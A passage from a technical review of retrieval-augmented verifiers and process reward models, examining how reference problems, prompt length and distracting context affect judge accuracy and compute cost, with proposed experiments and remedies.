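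The knowledge base adds 0.5 to 1.9 points overall, and the rest of the search adds 6.7 to 11.4. For Qwen3-235B, the overall gain is about 12 problems. The benefit is larger on the hardest sets, but on the medium-difficulty set this model dropped from 72.0% to 67.3%. When Lin, Ouyang and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing the test results lowered performance the most. The whole system used about 15% fewer tokens than an earlier tree search, partly because it also removes duplicate steps and corrects errors early.

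A correct but unusual approach starts at a disadvantage. Suppose two untried steps both have a *Q* of 0.6, but the familiar one has a *K* of 0.9 and the novel one 0.5. The familiar step leads by 0.2, so the search tries it first. If the resulting program does badly and the familiar step's *Q* falls to 0.3, the novel step moves ahead, 0.85 to 0.75, even before the bonus for untried steps. But if the familiar approach passes most of the tests, the search may keep refining it until the search stops after five rounds.

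Once the search does try the novel approach, its program can pass the tests and be accepted, however unfamiliar it looks. The problem is therefore milder than in proof grading, where an unfamiliar method can lower the grade itself. But this protection comes from running the code, and a written proof or a diagnosis can't be tested that way. Similarity alone would reward conventional answers. Lin, Ouyang and colleagues did not examine how often their system misses correct but unusual solutions.

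### Could worked problems help in medicine too?

None of these experiments tests whether giving a verifier worked problems improves its judgments. Med-PRM and PRA retrieve documents, and RPM-MCTS retrieves worked problems but doesn't give them to a verifier. RPM-MCTS's small gain shows that similarity to past solutions can help decide what to try first.

A direct comparison would be easy to run, because Med-PRM's training data already contains labelled solutions to thousands of MedQA questions. Researchers could fill the same 3,072 tokens with documents, labelled solutions to similar questions, or a mix of both, and train a verifier on each version. Documents should help most with false medical facts. Worked problems might help more when a solution skips a necessary step, since they show what a complete argument looks like. The PRM that Zheng, Wang and colleagues trained without retrieval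 caught only 53.4% of such omissions, its worst result for any kind of error.

PRA's method of deciding when to search could also work for reference problems, and might screen out the similar but misleading ones that BoostStep's threshold lets through. Comparing a judge's scores with and without each reference would show which references change its verdict. For labelled steps such as those in PRM800K, researchers could check whether the change was correct, then train a verifier to retrieve only references that are likely to correct its verdict.

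## When does a longer prompt make a verifier worse?

RetrievalPRM's average F1 was higher with reference problems in the prompt than with none, but it dipped slightly when there were three. Zhu and colleagues suspect this happened because the prompt was longer and the later problems were a poorer match.

The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because the third reference both lengthens the prompt and is, by the search program's ranking, less similar than the first two. The dip could also be chance, since it is probably smaller than the rough 2.5-point margin for comparing two average F1 scores. If length causes the dip, a developer should shorten the prompt, but if weak matches cause it, a larger pool or a better search would let the verifier use more references.

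### Longer input with nothing distracting in it

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of length separately from that of relevance. They split short tasks into the information needed ("evidence") and the question, and put filler between the two. The tasks were GSM8K problems, multiple-choice questions from MMLU, programming problems from HumanEval, and variable summation, a very simple task in which the model adds up three of the 50 variables listed in the prompt.

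The researchers used three kinds of filler. The first was essays by the investor Paul Graham, which have no bearing on the task, and the second was whitespace, which carries almost no information. In the third and strictest version, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it and only the distance between evidence and question grew. The table shows how many percentage points Llama-3.1-8B lost with the essays and with whitespace.

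| Task | Score without filler | 3,750 tokens of whitespace | 7,500 of whitespace | 30,000 of whitespace | 7,500 with essays | 30,000 with essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable summation | 96.0 | −5.0 | −8.0 | −48.0 | −59.0 | −85.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | −0.4 | −4.7 | −7.0 | −5.4 | −12.3 |
| MMLU | 63.2 | −11.5 | −15.9 | −20.2 | −21.4 | −24.2 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −10.4 | −12.2 | −31.7 | −20.1 | −47.6 |

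Failure to find the evidence does not explain these losses. In a separate run, Du and colleagues asked the model to copy out the evidence and question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama copied 97% of the MMLU problems perfectly, the same share as without filler, yet it answered far fewer of them correctly. Llama still lost 1.7 points on GSM8K and 11.3 on MMLU with 3,750 tokens of filler, all masked.

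Larger commercial models mostly lost less accuracy when whitespace was added. GPT-4o lost nothing on variable summation, at most 3.1 points on MMLU and HumanEval, and 7.0 to 8.5 points on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 scored 6 to 9 points higher on GSM8K with the whitespace. But a Claude model fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU at the longest setting. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had probably stopped answering in the required form. Du and colleagues ran each experiment once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

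In most of these experiments, the filler separates the evidence from the question. RetrievalPRM's reference problems come before the target problem, so they do not separate it from its solution. Du and colleagues also tested this arrangement by putting all the whitespace at the start. At 7,500 tokens, the shortest length they tested this way, Llama lost 5.6 points on GSM8K and 12.1 on MMLU. Mistral-7B, the other small model, lost 7.9 and 5.5.

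Two reference problems of 400 tokens each and two reference steps of 60 tokens each add 920 tokens to a prompt. The shortest filler in the experiments is four times as long, and the longest more than thirty times. The losses at 920 tokens could be very small, since Llama lost only 0.4 points on GSM8K at 3,750 tokens. But on MMLU, more than half of the loss at 30,000 tokens appeared by 3,750, so losses can begin at shorter lengths. RetrievalPRM is also built on a 7-billion-parameter model, close in size to the two with the largest losses.

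### Distracting text

The content of the filler also matters. At about 7,500 tokens, Llama lost 8 points on variable summation with whitespace and 59 with essays, while Mistral lost 4 with whitespace and 44 with essays. On GSM8K, Llama lost about the same with either, while Mistral lost 12 points with whitespace and 27.2 with essays. Du and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, which added irrelevant information to grade-school maths problems.

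A poorly matched reference problem might distract a verifier more per token than an essay about start-up companies, because it has numbers, equations and labels that the model could confuse with those in the solution it is judging. DeepSeek-R1 did worse on AIME problems when it saw easier whole problems as examples, which fits this idea, although it was solving problems and not judging solutions. Relevant text isn't always safe either, since five of the six proof graders had a larger average error with a marking scheme and a reference solution than with the scheme alone. However, GPT-4o's ratings became more consistent as its prompt grew to 64 examples, which is far more text than RetrievalPRM receives.

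### Where the target problem sits

*General Decision Models* (2026) tested how the position of information in a long prompt affects accuracy. It compared two large generative models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, with Jev, which chooses among set answers in a single pass without writing text. In one test, a single sentence in a prompt of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens contained the answer. All three models were least accurate when that sentence was near the middle, where Jev's accuracy fell to 80.4%. Earlier research had found the same pattern in generative models and called it "lost in the middle".

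On LongBench, a set of questions about long texts, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% for inputs of around 20,000 tokens. The two groups contain different questions, so some of this drop may come from harder questions. In two other tests, the researchers set the length at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and accuracy again fell as length increased for all three models.

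The position effect was found on general questions, not verification, but it is relevant to RetrievalPRM because of its prompt order. Suppose that the target problem has 100 tokens and each solution step has 60. When the model judges step 8, about 800 tokens of reference problems come before the target problem, and 600 tokens of solution steps and reference steps come after it. The target problem starts 53% of the way through this prompt, compared with 74% when the model judges step 1. If position matters in prompts this short, RetrievalPRM should use the target problem least reliably when it judges late steps. ProcessBench records where the first error is, so researchers could check this with existing results.

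### Judges that have to read a long context

Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *LongRM*, tested four reward models on pairs of answers to questions about texts of different lengths. Two were general language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B, and two had further training as judges. Most did well when the text had fewer than 1,000 tokens, and one of the trained judges was right nearly every time on questions about a single document. At 4,000 tokens, all four scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

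Some of the decline happens because models fail to follow instructions. On one task with 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored zero, which is worse than guessing. Tang and colleagues found that with long inputs the judges often broke the required answer format, ignored the text, or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. RetrievalPRM avoids some of these failures because it only has to choose between "+" and "-".

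Newer judges do much better. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested judges on 243 items from the same benchmark, some of them 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long. GPT-5.6 was right on 81.3% of them without reasoning and 82.7% with it. Jev and another single-pass model, pplx-decider, each scored 70.8%. On JudgeBench, which has much shorter inputs, the same two models scored 82.3% and 81.1%, close to the 84.4% of GPT-5.6 without reasoning. The longer inputs seem to have widened the gap. Reasoning cannot be the cause, because GPT-5.6 without reasoning wrote only a verdict and a probability.

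Both tests require the judge to find facts in the long text, so a longer text makes the task itself harder. A verifier could ignore its references and check the arithmetic, so the results probably overstate the harm from references of the same length.

ContextualJudgeBench uses inputs closer in length to RetrievalPRM's. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built it from 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries, each with a source text averaging about 1,050 tokens. The judge must use the text to decide which response is better, for instance because the other makes claims that the text does not support. It gets each pair twice, once in each order, and must choose correctly both times. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 20 models tested, succeeded on 55.3%.

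Accuracy generally fell as the texts got longer, but the eight parts of the benchmark differ in more than length, and the type of judgment clearly matters too. When asked to choose the more faithful response, o1 scored 84.4% on question answering, where texts averaged 414 tokens, and 59.2% on summaries, where they averaged 1,754. When asked to choose the more complete response, it scored 48.4% on question answering and 63.7% on summaries, even though the texts were again longer for summaries.

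The length of the responses mattered more than the length of the text. On responses of more than 256 tokens, six strong judges averaged 58% accuracy with the shortest texts and 21% with texts of more than about 1,000 tokens. On the shortest responses, they averaged 57% with the shortest texts and 64% with the longest, so longer texts did no harm there. If verifiers behave similarly, adding references would be riskiest when the solution being checked is long.

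### Examples for a grader that already knows the standard

None of these studies tests whether added examples affect a trained grader differently from an untrained one, but Suwida, Purwitasari and Sholikah (2026) did in *Automated Essay Scoring Berbahasa Indonesia Menggunakan Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using 312 answers by Indonesian school students to biology questions. They used Qwen3-4B both untuned and after LoRA training on questions, answers and teachers' scores. The system could add textbook passages to the prompt, and also two scored answers to the same question: the one most similar to the student's answer, and one whose score was furthest from the first one's.

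Suwida and colleagues ran eight setups with and without the scored answers. They used quadratic weighted kappa to measure agreement with the teachers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large errors most.

| Setup | Untuned, without examples | Untuned, with examples | Trained, without examples | Trained, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 0.645 | 0.763 | 0.815 | 0.798 |
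| Passages matched by meaning | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Passages matched by words (BM25) | 0.741 | 0.781 | 0.847 | 0.816 |
| Passages matched by weighted keywords | 0.767 | 0.786 | 0.815 | 0.814 |
| All three searches combined | 0.742 | 0.778 | 0.848 | 0.817 |
| Combined, plus similarity to a model answer | 0.746 | 0.778 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Same, with passages reranked | 0.728 | 0.791 | 0.835 | 0.819 |
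| Same, cut to the most relevant sentences | 0.695 | 0.781 | 0.816 | 0.855 |

Adding examples improved the untuned model's score in all eight setups, by 0.049 on average, but lowered the trained model's score in five of the eight. Suwida and colleagues conclude that the examples were redundant and interfered with a model that had already learned the teachers' standard. The figures support a weaker conclusion, because the trained model's score changed by only −0.006 on average and its best result came from a setup with examples.

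Prompt length does not explain the pattern either. The textbook passages also lengthened the prompt, but all seven setups with passages and no examples scored at least slightly higher than the bare trained model. Three of the seven also included the similarity signal, which may have helped. With the untuned model, the combined search scored 0.742, while the keyword search alone scored 0.767. Suwida and colleagues attribute the lower score to a longer, more repetitive prompt, but the other two searches also scored 0.742 on their own.

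The trained model in the study apparently learned without references in its prompt and then received them when scoring. This is close to a comparison that is missing for RetrievalPRM. A verifier trained this way might gain little from references because it never learned to use them. But the study's examples, like GUIDE's, answer the same question that the student answered, so the result may not carry over to reference problems.

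### What references cost

References also take computation, even if they do no harm. Take a solution with eight steps of 60 tokens each and a problem of 100 tokens, and leave out the general instructions. The prompt for step *j* contains the problem and *j* steps. Over eight prompts, that adds up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{8}(100 + 60j) = 2{,}960$$

tokens. Two reference problems of 400 tokens and two reference steps of 60 add 920 tokens to each prompt, for a total of 2,960 + 8 × 920 = 10,320. A PRM that scores every step in one pass over the solution reads only 580.

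Much of the extra text is the same from one prompt to the next, and software can reuse stored results for it. In this kind of language model, the internal results for a token depend only on the text up to and including that token, so the software can reuse them until the first difference between two prompts. It has to recompute everything from there on.

From one RetrievalPRM prompt to the next, the reference problems, the target problem and all but the latest of the earlier steps stay the same. The reference steps change with each target step, and the software has to process most target steps twice as a result. For example, step 3 comes after its reference steps when the model judges it, but directly after step 2 when the model judges step 4. The software has to process step 3 again because the text before it has changed. The first prompt needs 1,080 new tokens, and each of the other seven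 needs 240 for step *j* − 1, two reference steps and step *j*.

| Method | Input tokens | New tokens with stored results |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, no references | 580 | 580 |
| One prompt per step, no references | 2,960 | 580 |
| One prompt per step, reference problems only | 9,360 | 1,380 |
| One prompt per step, reference problems and steps | 10,320 | 2,760 |

Reference steps appear to add little to the figure in the first column, but they double the figure in the second. They raised RetrievalPRM's average F1 by 0.8 points, which is well within the margin of error.

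Storage helps even more in best-of-N selection. All candidate solutions to a problem share the same reference problems, because the search uses only the problem statement. With 64 candidates of this size, storage cuts the total from about 660,000 tokens to 120,000. But the model still has to attend to the stored text, so storage doesn't remove any harm that a long prompt does to accuracy.

### A test that separates length from relevance

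Researchers could find out why RetrievalPRM did worse with three references by keeping the first two fixed and changing only the text in the third place, while keeping its token count the same. The F1 scores in this table are invented.

| Third place | F1 | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 66.0 | |
| Neutral text, such as whitespace | 65.6 | Length: −0.4 |
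| Random labelled problem | 64.5 | Distraction: −1.1 |
| Third most similar problem | 65.2 | Relevance: +0.7 |

With these numbers, the third reference lowers F1 by 0.8 points, and most of the harm comes from distraction. A better search would be the remedy, since a third problem as useful as the first might more than offset the harm from its length. If the neutral text alone caused the whole drop, a better search could offset the drop but not remove its cause.

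A comparison of random and similar reference problems should give both sets the same mix of "+" and "-" labels and report accuracy on flawed and correct solutions separately. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a change in the verifier's strictness for an effect of relevance. The verifier should also have trained on prompts with zero to three references and some neutral filler, or it may react to an unfamiliar format.

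Effects this small would be hard to detect even with the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench. Comparing verdicts on the same solution across conditions would help, as would having more places to fill. Filling eight places with 400 tokens each would add 3,200 tokens, nearly as many as the shortest filler in Du and colleagues' main experiments. It would also show whether the loss grows steadily or appears only beyond some length.

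### Remedies

The remedy with the largest measured effect is to have the model copy out the relevant material and then answer from a new, shorter prompt that contains only the copy. This raised Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays from 35.5% to 66.7%. Shortening the prompt explains only part of the gain, since the method also raised the model's score from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler to remove. It raised GPT-4o's scores by up to 4 points on two question-answering tasks with many documents. Du and colleagues note that the method depends on accurate copying, and they did not report results on these two tasks for the open models because those models often failed to find the right documents.

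A verifier could use the same idea by first picking the reference relevant to the step, then judging the step using only that reference. RetrievalPRM would need a second model or different training to do this, because it outputs only one character. The extra prompt would also use more compute than it saved if the references were short.

Asking the judge to follow more structured steps within the same long prompt seems to help little. Xu and colleagues had judges check each of two responses against the text before comparing them, and accuracy barely changed. Taking a majority vote over ten sampled verdicts rarely helped either.

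Shortening a prompt can also lower a model's score. Suwida and colleagues kept only the sentences most similar to the question, up to eight of them. Without examples, this lowered the scores of both the untuned and the trained model, and the researchers think that for the untuned model it removed sentences that connected one idea to the next. With examples, the trained model's score rose from 0.819 to 0.855. Such cuts would probably damage a labelled solution more than a textbook passage. Each step in a solution relies on earlier ones, so dropping a whole reference problem is safer than shortening it.

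Special training can make small judges better at long inputs. Tang and colleagues found the relevant passages, had a strong model judge the answers from those alone, and then restored the rest of the text. This produced long training examples with reliable labels. They mixed in ordinary short examples and added a second training stage that rewarded explanations consistent with the verdict. Qwen3-8B's average on their benchmark rose from 31.3 to 43.9, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9. Random choices would average 37.5, so even the improved model was far from reliable. Two standard ways of extending a model's input length gave smaller gains on long texts and made another judge clearly worse on short ones, so they would be a poor choice for a verifier whose prompts have about 1,500 tokens.

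At that length, a developer can try simpler changes, such as using two reference problems instead of three, which RetrievalPRM's own results weakly support. A developer could also repeat the target problem just before the step being judged, so that it doesn't appear only in the middle of the prompt. This is so far untested, and in the example above it would add 800 tokens over eight prompts.
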